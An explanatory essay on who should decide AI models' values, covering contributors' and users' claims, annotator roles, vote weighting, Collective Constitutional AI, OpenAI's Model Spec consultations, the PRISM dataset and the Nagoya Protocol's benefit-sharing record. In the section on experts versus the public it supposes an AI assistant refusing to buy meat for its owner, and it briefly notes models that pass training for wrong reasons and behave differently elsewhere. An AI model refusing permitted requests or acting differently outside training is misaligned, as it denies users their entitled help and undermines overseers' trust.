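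The rival view is that people earn influence by contributing. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and members of a rowing club, who pay its subscriptions and maintain its boats, vote on its rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions earlier research that attributes part of the strength of modern AI to the many people who generate its data, and describes them as "co-designers". If that is right, it seems odd to give them no more say than someone who has just opened a free account. Contributors may also feel partly responsible for what a model does. The heating engineer could reasonably mind if a model trained on his posts gave advice that got someone killed.

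Free-software projects are probably the best precedent for this view. The people who write the code decide what goes into it, even though users greatly outnumber them, and few users think this is unfair.

These examples support the view less than they seem to. A founder who sells all her shares loses her vote to the buyer. Shareholders' votes therefore depend on what they stand to lose now, not on what they once put in, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey can list shareholder voting as an example of their own principle. The novelist, by contrast, still has her eleven books if the developer goes bankrupt. The rowers have to live under the rules they vote on. Free-software maintainers have to do the work their decisions create, and a user who dislikes those decisions can copy the code and run a different version, which users of a closed model can't do. "Co-designer" also overstates the role of someone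 who was trying to help a stranger bleed a radiator. The engineer's sense of being implicated is reasonable, but it better supports letting him withdraw his posts than giving him a vote on how the model answers everyone else.

The philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), argues that no general principle can settle who gets a say. Being affected by a decision is not enough, since a rejected suitor has no vote on whom the other person marries, and candidates for a lectureship don't sit on the hiring committee. Being bound by a decision is not enough either, because I may keep you out of my flat without consulting you. Valentini thinks the answer depends on what a practice is for, which values are at stake, and what is feasible. A university department might reasonably let all its members choose a new colleague, appoint a small committee, or bring in outsiders. Democracy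 is one such arrangement, and people justify it by what it does for equality, stability and basic rights.

Valentini tests this on her own case. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she had no vote in the Brexit referendum or in the US presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more, even to her, yet felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. Neither principle explains this. Valentini suggests that including long-term EU residents would have been easy, and that Britain was changing the terms on which they had come. She also considers an argument from contribution, that years of cooperation had made these residents "moral citizens". She doubts that this explains the unfairness, since most of them could have applied for citizenship.

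People who wrote for a forum and later found their posts in a training set can fairly say that the terms they posted under were changed. Their grievance concerns the use of their posts, so it would justify consulting them before the platform sold its archive, but not giving them extra votes on a model's medical advice, which those terms never covered.

If Valentini is right, we should first ask what each decision about a model is for. She also separates who should decide from how they should decide. The interests of affected people often belong to the second question, so a developer might have to take patients' interests seriously without giving every patient a vote.

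### What are raters doing when they rate?

Of all contributors, paid annotators come closest to deciding how a model behaves. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne describes three roles for them. They can extend the designers' judgment to more cases, supply evidence about a fact or about a community's views, or hold authority, so that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct.

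Each role requires a different way of choosing raters, checking their work and combining their ratings. Suppose ten raters look at a joke and seven call it offensive.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their work | What to do with seven against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to agree with the designers | Compare ratings with the designers' own answers | Treat the three as mistakes |
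| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree with one another | Usually go with the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't use agreement as a test, because real communities disagree | Keep the figure of 70% |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't use agreement with each other or with the designers | Majority rule is the usual starting point, but fairness to minorities may require something else |

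Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them at least 75% of the time. In an Anthropic project that year, researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which fits the evidence role. Jury learning, a technique that lets a developer choose whose judgments count and in what proportions, comes closest to the authority role.

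Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of recruiting a representative panel, because a developer that drops the members who disagree with its staff keeps only those who give the staff's own answers. Mixing them may also mislead the public. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, and so appear to pass on responsibility for harm for which it is still responsible.

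The pharmacist's scoring instructions put her in the extending role. Coyne would probably want to use her as evidence on some questions, because she knows more than the designers about factual matters such as whether a dose is safe. Coyne thinks a company may follow its own taste on a model's tone, but recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should refuse to take a side.

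In Coyne's view, a lone annotator has no authority, but a group can acquire some if it is random or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Neither condition depends on how much labour or data the group's members supplied. So even contributors who deliberately shape a model's behaviour would not gain a right to decide its values by contributing.

### Could authors of scraped text have any of these roles?

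Contributors can't extend the designers' judgment, since most of them wrote before the designers had made any decisions. They do supply evidence, though, because, as Coyne points out, a model relies on their writing when it applies a written principle such as "avoid harm".

Contributors' writing is not very good evidence of what people in general think. Someone who posted every day for ten years counts for far more than someone who posted once, and people who never went online don't count at all. A text also doesn't always express its author's opinions. Novelists, for example, can write persuasive characters whose views they reject. A survey of a few thousand well-chosen people would be a much better guide to public opinion on a specific question, because researchers could ask them about it directly.

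It is even harder to argue that contributors should have authority over a model's values. People whose writing was scraped are not a representative group, no developer has agreed to be bound by them, and they never gave a view on what the model's values should be. A developer could ask them, but it often doesn't know who they are. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that compares the governance of blockchains and AI, concludes that meaningful public input on the huge pretraining datasets is probably infeasible, and that participation has more value at later stages such as fine-tuning. At those stages a developer can recruit anyone, and it has no obvious reason to prefer people who wrote a lot on the web.

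### Votes by data and votes by use

Imagine that three groups disagree about how a model should handle medical questions. Group X supplied 70% of the training data and makes up 10% of the users. Its members have been online for decades and mostly live near good clinics. Group Y supplied 30% of the data and makes up 30% of the users. Group Z supplied none and makes up 60% of the users, many of whom live a day's travel from a doctor. X wants the model to send people with medical questions to a professional (policy A). Y and Z want it to answer as fully as it can (policy B).

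If the developer weights votes by data, A wins by 70 to 30. If it weights them by use, B wins by 90 to 10. It could also compromise by giving data a weight of *w* and use a weight of 1 − *w*. A's share is then 0.7*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), or 0.1 + 0.6*w*. A therefore wins only if *w* is above two-thirds, which means data counts for more than twice as much as use.

One way to choose between the weightings is to imagine explaining the result to the people who lost. Under data weighting, the developer would have to tell someone in Z that the model won't discuss her son's fever because people like her hadn't written enough online. She could answer that she had no internet connection until last year, that X's posts have no bearing on what her son needs, and that people in X have doctors. I can't think of a good reply. X's contribution might be a reason to pay X, but rewarding X with more say over the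 model's values would leave her without the model's help.

Under use weighting, the developer would have to tell X that it lost because far more people, with at least as much at stake, wanted something else. X could correctly object that the model wouldn't exist without its data, but a hospital wouldn't exist without its builders either, and they don't set its visiting hours. X might have a better complaint if it lost every vote. Coyne notes that people who lose under majority rule have more reason to accept the result when they have a chance of winning on other issues.

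Weighting votes by use is easier to justify here only because people who use the model more also tend to have more at stake. Suppose the policy were instead about whether the model should help employers guess which job applicants are likely to become pregnant. Employers use the model, but many of the applicants may not, so a vote weighted by use would leave the decision to employers, who stand to gain from the guesses.

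X could also win fairly on a question where its members had much more at stake. If each of them had *k* times as much at stake as each member of Y and Z, X's total would be 10*k* against 90, so X would win if *k* were above 9. That is implausible for medical advice, but quite plausible for a rule about whether the model may repeat things that members of X once wrote in private. The developer could then explain the result to Z by describing what would happen to X, without mentioning who supplied more data.

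### The case for leaving it to the developer or to experts

All of this assumes that someone outside the company should decide. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that broader participation does not meet a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it creates injustices, is morally short-sighted with blind spots of its own, and is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices people complain about. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

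The objection about resources seems especially strong for a global model. The user in Z with the sick child has less time for a panel on AI policy than a retired member of X, and people with free evenings are more likely to take part in open consultations. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing participants at random and paying them, though that costs money.

The objection about duplication is weaker, because legislatures can ban particular uses of a chatbot but won't decide how readily it should discuss a fever. If the public doesn't decide such things, the company's staff will. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but allow that democratization may have real drawbacks.

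The other option is to let experts choose a model's values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare democratic approaches, in which affected people choose a model's norms, with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to specialists in ethics. They point out that collecting ratings from many people does not make an approach democratic, since experts could decide what the ratings should be. Constitutions and human ratings are ways to put norms into a model, and either affected people or experts could supply those norms.

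One argument for letting the public choose a model's values is that people may know more about their own needs than ethicists do. Another is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has a 40% chance, the vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Voters who all read the same news also aren't independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also support using a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but many supporters of democratic alignment start from doubt about whether moral questions have one.

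Others who want the public to have a say are less concerned with results. They think it is wrong to impose values on people who don't share them. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner, and list what supporters of this argument would need to show: that such a refusal can coerce users, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid or justify it in some other way.

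Whether the refusal is coercive depends on the alternatives. If the owner can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the refusal may be coercive. Having models with different values available would therefore remove much of the problem without a vote. In the medical case, X could use a cautious model while Y and Z used a frank one.

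Being able to switch models is a good answer for users, but not for people affected by someone else's use of a model. A job applicant can't choose which model the employer runs. Switching also helps little if all the major developers settle on similar values. So the case for a public say seems strongest where people can't avoid a model's effects, whether or not they contributed data.

Democratic procedures also need justifying, because any vote has rules, such as one person, one vote, that somebody may reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem, which is similar to the boundary problem. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on norms too thin to guide a model.

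One method experts have for acting under moral doubt is to multiply how good or bad an act would be on each moral view by the probability that the view is right, then add the results. If there is a 70% chance that answering a risky question is mildly good (+1) and a 30% chance that it is seriously wrong (−10), the total is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so under this method the model should decline. But someone has to choose the −10, and the mother in Z might have chosen a different number.

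Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own. They suggest combining them, for example by asking the public which considerations matter and letting experts add any that were missed. They also suggest safeguards against a monopoly or a set of models that are too alike. Dividing the work between the public and experts seems sensible for the medical policy, because the pharmacist and her colleagues know what a wrong dose does, and people in Z know what it is like to have nobody to ask. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give the pharmacist extra votes for her expertise, but they see nothing wrong with her persuading the voters.

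Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that listening to those whose lives a system affects is part of treating them as equals, which is a further reason to consult people. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may simply have discovered that the division was already the best available. The result also doesn't show that a mass vote would have the same effect, because talking over a division with a few others is very different from being one of a billion users.

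### Matters that concern contributors specially

A middle position would give contributors a say only over the aspects of a model's behaviour that affect them much more than other people. Angell and Huseby's example of three voters and three proposals can illustrate this. Suppose the voters are the novelist, the engineer and one of the elders from the community with the radio archive. The novelist wants the model to refuse to imitate living authors by name, the engineer wants it to link to the forums it learned from, and the elder wants it not to perform the families' songs. Each cares a great deal about their own proposal and is mildly against the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If each voter's stake in their own proposal is larger than the other two voters' stakes in it combined, votes weighted by stake pass all three.

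This is close to what many creative workers ask for. Almost all of those interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), which also discusses credit and payment, wanted developers to ask before training on their work. One programmer would be much more reluctant to agree if a model could learn enough from their code to threaten their job prospects. These requests mostly concern contributors' own work and its consequences for them. But as *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) points out, a community could agree to training and still have no real influence over how anyone later uses or changes the model.

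Users also have a stake, which is a difficulty for the middle position. Suppose the novelist's interest in not being imitated is worth 1,000 units, and 5,000 readers would each get one unit of pleasure from a new chapter in her style. She would lose if the readers could vote. To protect her, the middle position would have to give her a right to decide, as people have about whom to marry, instead of adding up everybody's interests. Such a right is easy to defend for private chats and for passing off a model's work as hers, but harder for style, because human writers may imitate her style freely and readers have a real interest in it.

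Contribution matters less to this position than its name suggests. The novelist's claim rests on the policy affecting her specially, and she would have the same reason to object to the imitation if her books had never been in the training data. People who supplied data are often specially affected, so looking for contributors is a practical way for a developer to find some of the people it should ask. But it misses others, such as the elders, who supplied no recordings.

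They also show that narrowing the question doesn't remove the boundary problem. Indigenous peoples have their own arguments for authority over material like the radio archive, which don't depend on individual stakes. But if the developer asked the people specially concerned whether its model may sing the songs, it would have to decide whether to include the singer's granddaughter, who lives in the capital and wants to learn her family's songs.

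## Whose values do models now reflect, and has public input changed them?

Employees of AI developers write down how a model should behave, train it to do so, and sometimes ask outsiders for their opinions, though political philosophers haven't settled who should make these decisions.

### How later training overrides contributors' writing

After pretraining, a model tends to continue a text as the people who wrote its training data most likely would have. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* gives the example of a request for an anthrax recipe, to which the most likely reply may be the recipe. Later training makes the model decline the request.

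Developers commonly train a model by rewarding high-scoring answers and penalising large departures from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to *p* × e^(*r*/β), where *p* is the answer's probability before this training and *r* is its score. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

Nine in ten forum posts about faulty gas valves might explain how to repair one, while the tenth, like the retired heating engineer's, tells people to leave the valve alone. A model pretrained on those posts might then give the cautious answer 10% of the time. If cautious answers score 4 points higher than repair steps and β is 1, the odds of a cautious answer rise about 55-fold, and the model gives one 86% of the time. If repair steps score 4 points higher, cautious answers fall to 0.2%. The posts are the same in both cases, so the difference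 comes from the scores.

Contributors' writing still matters because it supplies the range of behaviour that developers can select from. A response with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its score. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes models as picking up ways of speaking, reasoning and choosing from human text, after which developers choose which patterns to reinforce and which to set aside.

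OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's models depart from its published rules. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, accidentally contradict them, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests, newer models followed the rules more closely than older ones, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

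### Being in the data and taking part in decisions

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between inclusion and participation. People whose writing is in a training set are included, but they have no meaningful say in what the resulting system will be like. To participate, they would have to know that there is a decision to make and be able to affect it by disagreeing. A model may have learned a good deal about how people excuse violence from the crime novelist's murderers, but nobody asked her how the model should discuss it.

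Chatbot users are closer to participating, since they can react to what a model does. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) observe in *Co-Constructing Alignment* that users supply data but have limited influence over how developers define values. They held workshops with 12 researchers who used language models in their work. The participants imagined sliders and maps for adjusting a model's behaviour, and some treated deliberately not using the model as a response to bad behaviour. The group was small and drawn from the organisers' own networks, so it can't show how common such refusal is. But a developer that learns only from ratings will miss these refusals, because people who don't use a model don't rate it.

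Raters give their opinions deliberately, but they are often unrepresentative of people in general. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note that many are crowdworkers, technology workers or students. They add that OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined their judgments into a single score. A rater who thought an answer was honest but unkind could not pass that distinction on to the model.

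Finished models treat some groups worse than others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite studies that found discrimination by age and caste, along with recent work on a "colonial" or "silicon" gaze in how AI systems portray people and places. They say that most developers don't address these biases. Such a bias could come from the data, the raters or the principles, and testing a finished model isn't enough to identify the source. To measure the effect of the principles, researchers have to change only the principles.

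### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues tested what would happen if members of the public supplied a model's principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research organisation, ran the experiment.

They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not let them match by race. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore lacked the people who knew least about AI, many of whom would later have to deal with it.

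Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. (AI agents can now send emails, so anyone repeating the exercise would probably have to keep that one.)

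Polis sorted the participants by their votes into two groups, one about twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other, so a large group couldn't simply outvote a small one. A statement supported by 99% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one would score 0.99 × 0.65, or 0.64. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74. The first would rank lower despite having slightly more support overall, about 87%.

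Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Finally, they trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. Both models used the same pretraining data, human ratings for helpfulness, and settings, including random seeds. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

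| Measure | Model with public principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. That small advantage for Anthropic's principles was barely statistically significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

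The two models also handled controversial questions differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other refused to answer. On questions from political opinion surveys, though, the public's model more often declined to give a view. As a result, its answers matched those of Americans less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal.

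Training on principles chosen by Americans made a model's answers resemble American opinion a little less. People may not want a chatbot to push opinions, even ones they share, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Comparing a model's answers with opinion polls is therefore a poor test of whether the model behaves as people want.

The experiment gives good evidence that public principles can change a model without making it noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. It gives weaker evidence about how well the model followed those principles, which the researchers could not measure directly. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants chose among statements, but the researchers chose the participants, the opening examples, the scoring rule and the cut-off.

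### What developers did next

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The company thinks a model that understands these reasons will cope better with unfamiliar situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but its announcement mentions no public vote. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations that can train later versions, so a few authors' wording can affect a very large amount of training data.

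Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. After one session on how people develop good character, the company gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, although Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause to reflect made the difference. The discussions influenced what the company tried, but in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence and had no authority.

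OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work the model does for them. A user's request that ChatGPT be blunter, for example, affects only her own conversations.

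OpenAI did ask the public about those defaults. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, which participants were not asked to read, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

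The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with people, whatever the Spec said. OpenAI also chose the prompts. The result compares people's preferences with the model's reading of the Spec and doesn't directly measure how ChatGPT behaves.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered dangers that participants had not, such as the mass manipulation that looser rules might allow. The company was less willing to let public preferences change its higher-ranking rules, and it did not check the final proposals with participants. So public input has changed OpenAI's published rules, but only where its staff agreed.

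Consulting more people doesn't by itself give them more control. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reported that nearly 81,000 Claude users had described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The 1,002 Americans in the earlier experiment had more say over a model's principles, because researchers had agreed in advance to train a model on the participants' choices.

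### When people agree on a word

A developer that wanted to follow public opinion would still have trouble determining what it was. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then gave feedback on answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, focused on controversial and value-laden subjects. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see how the results depend on whom a developer asks.

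In June 2026, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale reanalysed the answers to one open question, which asked participants to write a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. One researcher sorted all the answers by the values they expressed, and a second person independently sorted a tenth of them.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Some of the people who asked for it wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, others wanted to see all sides and judge for themselves, and others wanted facts even if these were unpopular or "politically incorrect". A single answer about vaccine safety is unlikely to satisfy all of them. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked about COVID vaccines, got factually correct replies and considered them propaganda.

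People disagreed openly on other subjects. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say), 106 wanted them, 38 objected, and 18 had mixed feelings. If a developer fits a single score to preferences like these and trains a model on it, the model will become more human-like for everyone, including people who find that creepy.

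People's ratings may also conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but it shows how raters who value truth could unknowingly train a model to be less truthful.

The reanalysis has its own limits. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that only one African country and two South American ones are represented. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention truth may have taken it for granted. The two people sorting the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding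 that people meant different things by "truth", which is clear from their answers.

This finding makes the consensus in the Anthropic experiment less impressive. Most votes there were lopsided, and Huang and colleagues concluded that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. But almost anyone can agree with a merged statement that an AI should be "thoughtful, truthful and honest", and the scoring rule filtered out statements that divided the two groups. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a similar case from another study, in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to each student.

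Asking people to rank specific answers, as OpenAI did, avoids some of this vagueness. But participants judged each case separately and never had to trade one principle off against another, which OpenAI acknowledges as a weakness. A better exercise would probably show people particular answers, explain the tradeoffs of each choice, and give them time to argue about them.

### What an exercise for contributors would have to measure

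None of these exercises recruited people because they had supplied training data. Huang and colleagues wanted a cross-section of American adults, OpenAI and the PRISM researchers wanted a varied group from many countries, and Anthropic invited its users. Many participants had surely contributed data, but nobody asked them to speak as contributors.

Researchers who did recruit contributors would first need to establish whether contributors want anything different from other people. They would have to compare them with non-contributors of similar age, income, country and experience with AI, since people who post a lot online are unusual in other ways too. Suppose 55% of contributors and 50% of everyone else favour some rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or more than 3,000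 in all. The Anthropic experiment had 1,002 participants and PRISM had 1,500.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to sample people or text. If they picked posts at random from the heating engineer's forum and invited the people who wrote them, he would be thousands of times more likely to be invited than someone who had asked one question about a thermostat. Sampling from a list of members would give both the same chance. The two methods could produce quite different results, so the researchers should report both.

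The questions should cover how developers use contributors' work and, separately, how a model should treat everyone. If contributors differed from other people only on matters such as credit, payment and imitation, a developer would have reason to consult them on those matters alone. If they also differed on medical advice, the developer would learn that its user surveys were missing some views. The researchers should also ask what each person stood to gain or lose, because a difference of opinion wouldn't by itself show that contributors had more at stake. They should then explain how training works and repeat the questions, in case people's answers change.

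The researchers could test whether contributors' answers made any difference by copying the Anthropic design and training two models that differed only in whether their principles came from contributors or the general public. Both groups could then judge the models' responses without knowing which model produced them.

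## What has the Nagoya Protocol delivered, and would its design suit training data?

Governments have tried since the 1990s to make companies share what they earn from other countries' plants, animals and microbes. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty signed in 1992, recognised that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, which foreign collectors had often treated as free to take. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 set out how to apply that principle to genetic resources, meaning useful biological material that contains genes. It took effect in 2014 and had 142 members by March 2026. The United States, home to many of the largest drug and AI companies, has joined neither treaty.

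The Nagoya Protocol formally gives providers much of what data contributors ask for, including a contract and the right to refuse, but it has brought most providers very little money.

### From permission to payment

Suppose a German skincare company wants to study a resin from a tree in Namibia. If Namibia has written the protocol into its own law, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Namibia has sovereignty over the tree as a genetic resource, so its government decides who may take samples and for what purpose.
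2. The company asks for prior informed consent, which is permission given before use by someone who knows what the use is. A Namibian authority can refuse. If an Indigenous or local community holds the resource, or knows how to use it, the company may need that community's consent as well.
3. The two sides negotiate mutually agreed terms. This contract might include an access fee, payments when a product passes certain milestones, royalties, or training for local scientists.
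4. The authority issues a permit and publishes it on an international website. The published permit serves as a certificate that other countries recognise.
5. In Germany, a checkpoint (an office that monitors the use of genetic resources) can ask the company for its certificate.

Namibia has most control before the samples leave. Afterwards it depends on officials at checkpoints in other countries, and many countries have no checkpoint. The Convention's secretariat assessed the protocol in 2026, and the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) circulated much of the assessment with its own proposed changes. The secretariat found that 46% of members had set up at least one checkpoint. The share was 94% among Western European and similar states, 35% in Africa, and 27% in Asia and the Pacific. The German company would probably face a checkpoint, but a competitor in Asia might not.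 The secretariat also found that countries worried about misuse abroad tend to make their access rules stricter, which burdens honest applicants too.

Lawson, Englezos and Rourke (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines*, trace the Nagoya Protocol's approach back to a deal between Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute and Merck, an American drug company. Merck provided money and technology in return for being allowed to search the country's rainforests for useful chemicals. The deal had one buyer and one seller, and the buyer couldn't enter the forest without permission.

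South Africa's agreement on rooibos, a shrub whose leaves make a red herbal tea, is closer to the situation in AI. The Khoi and San peoples used the plant long before anyone farmed it for sale, but the industry was about a century old by the time their councils asked for a share. In 2019, after about nine years of talks, the industry agreed to pay a levy of 1.5% of the price processors pay growers for the crop. The Khoi and San split the money equally. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

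If a processor pays 40 rand for a kilo of leaf, the levy is 0.60 rand. If shops sell that kilo as tea for 240 rand, the Khoi and San get 0.25% of what customers spend. But nobody had to trace which families first taught settlers to brew the tea. It helped that rooibos farming is confined to one small region, that the Khoi and San had councils to represent them, and that South African law requires companies to share benefits from traditional knowledge.

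### How much money have providers received?

In the first half of 2026, governments uploaded 103 national reports on how they were carrying out the protocol, the first since it took effect. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, reviewed them all. Sixty-five of the countries had laws on access and benefit-sharing, but only 22 reported receiving any money. The rest reported zero or left the space blank. The 22 countries received about $54 million in total, over periods that averaged eight and a half years, and five of them received about 92% of it.

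| Country | Money reported | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | about 8 years |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | about 7 years |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | nearly 8 years |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | about 7 years |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | about 25 years |

The other 17 countries received about $4.6 million between them, or some $270,000 each for the whole period.

In 2022, governments set a target of raising at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity. *Biodiversity*, an analysis by the African think tank Power Shift Africa, puts the funding shortfall at $700 billion a year. Contracts over individual plants were never likely to close that gap, so it is fairer to compare the payments with what companies spend on following the rules. Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a single large company spends several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year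 on this, and over $10 million in a few cases. All the providers together received about $6.2 million a year. If twenty large companies each spent $1 million a year on lawyers, permits and tracking systems, their total would be more than three times what the providers received.

The two lawyers have a stake in this comparison. Their firm advises companies on these laws, so it earns some of what companies spend on compliance, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a newer UN fund that might replace many of the contracts. The cost figures come from their own practice, and outsiders can't easily check them. The $54 million figure is more reliable because the Convention's secretariat reached a very similar amount from the same reports.

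It is less clear why the total is so low. Van Vooren and Gevrenova deny that companies are dodging payment. But a company can legally avoid paying by working on something else and never applying for a permit, and Lawson and colleagues cite evidence that national laws have reduced the collection of biological samples. If so, some countries lost research as well as royalties. The total may also be low because many payments fall due only when a product reaches the market. The secretariat expects benefit-sharing to spread as countries gain experience, and India's $35 million suggests that a country with a working system can collect a worthwhile sum.

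The countries' figures also don't show how much money reached a forest or a village. Administering Brazil's national benefit-sharing fund cost at least $315,000 between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of all the money Brazil reported. That excludes the cost of reviewing permits or enforcing the law.

### Benefits other than money

Providers have more often received non-monetary benefits than money. According to the secretariat, about two thirds of the countries that require prior informed consent reported such benefits. Members also credited the protocol with supporting local jobs, technology transfer and their own research capacity. A working genetics laboratory may be worth more to a country than a small royalty. But the secretariat says that countries still need to document the quality and value of these benefits, so the two-thirds figure could include countries that received only a short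 workshop.

Provider countries also wanted recognition. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, otherwise critical of the protocol, describe it as part of a cultural shift towards treating genetic resources as national heritage. Before that shift, a botanist who took seeds home might not have thought that anyone's permission was needed.

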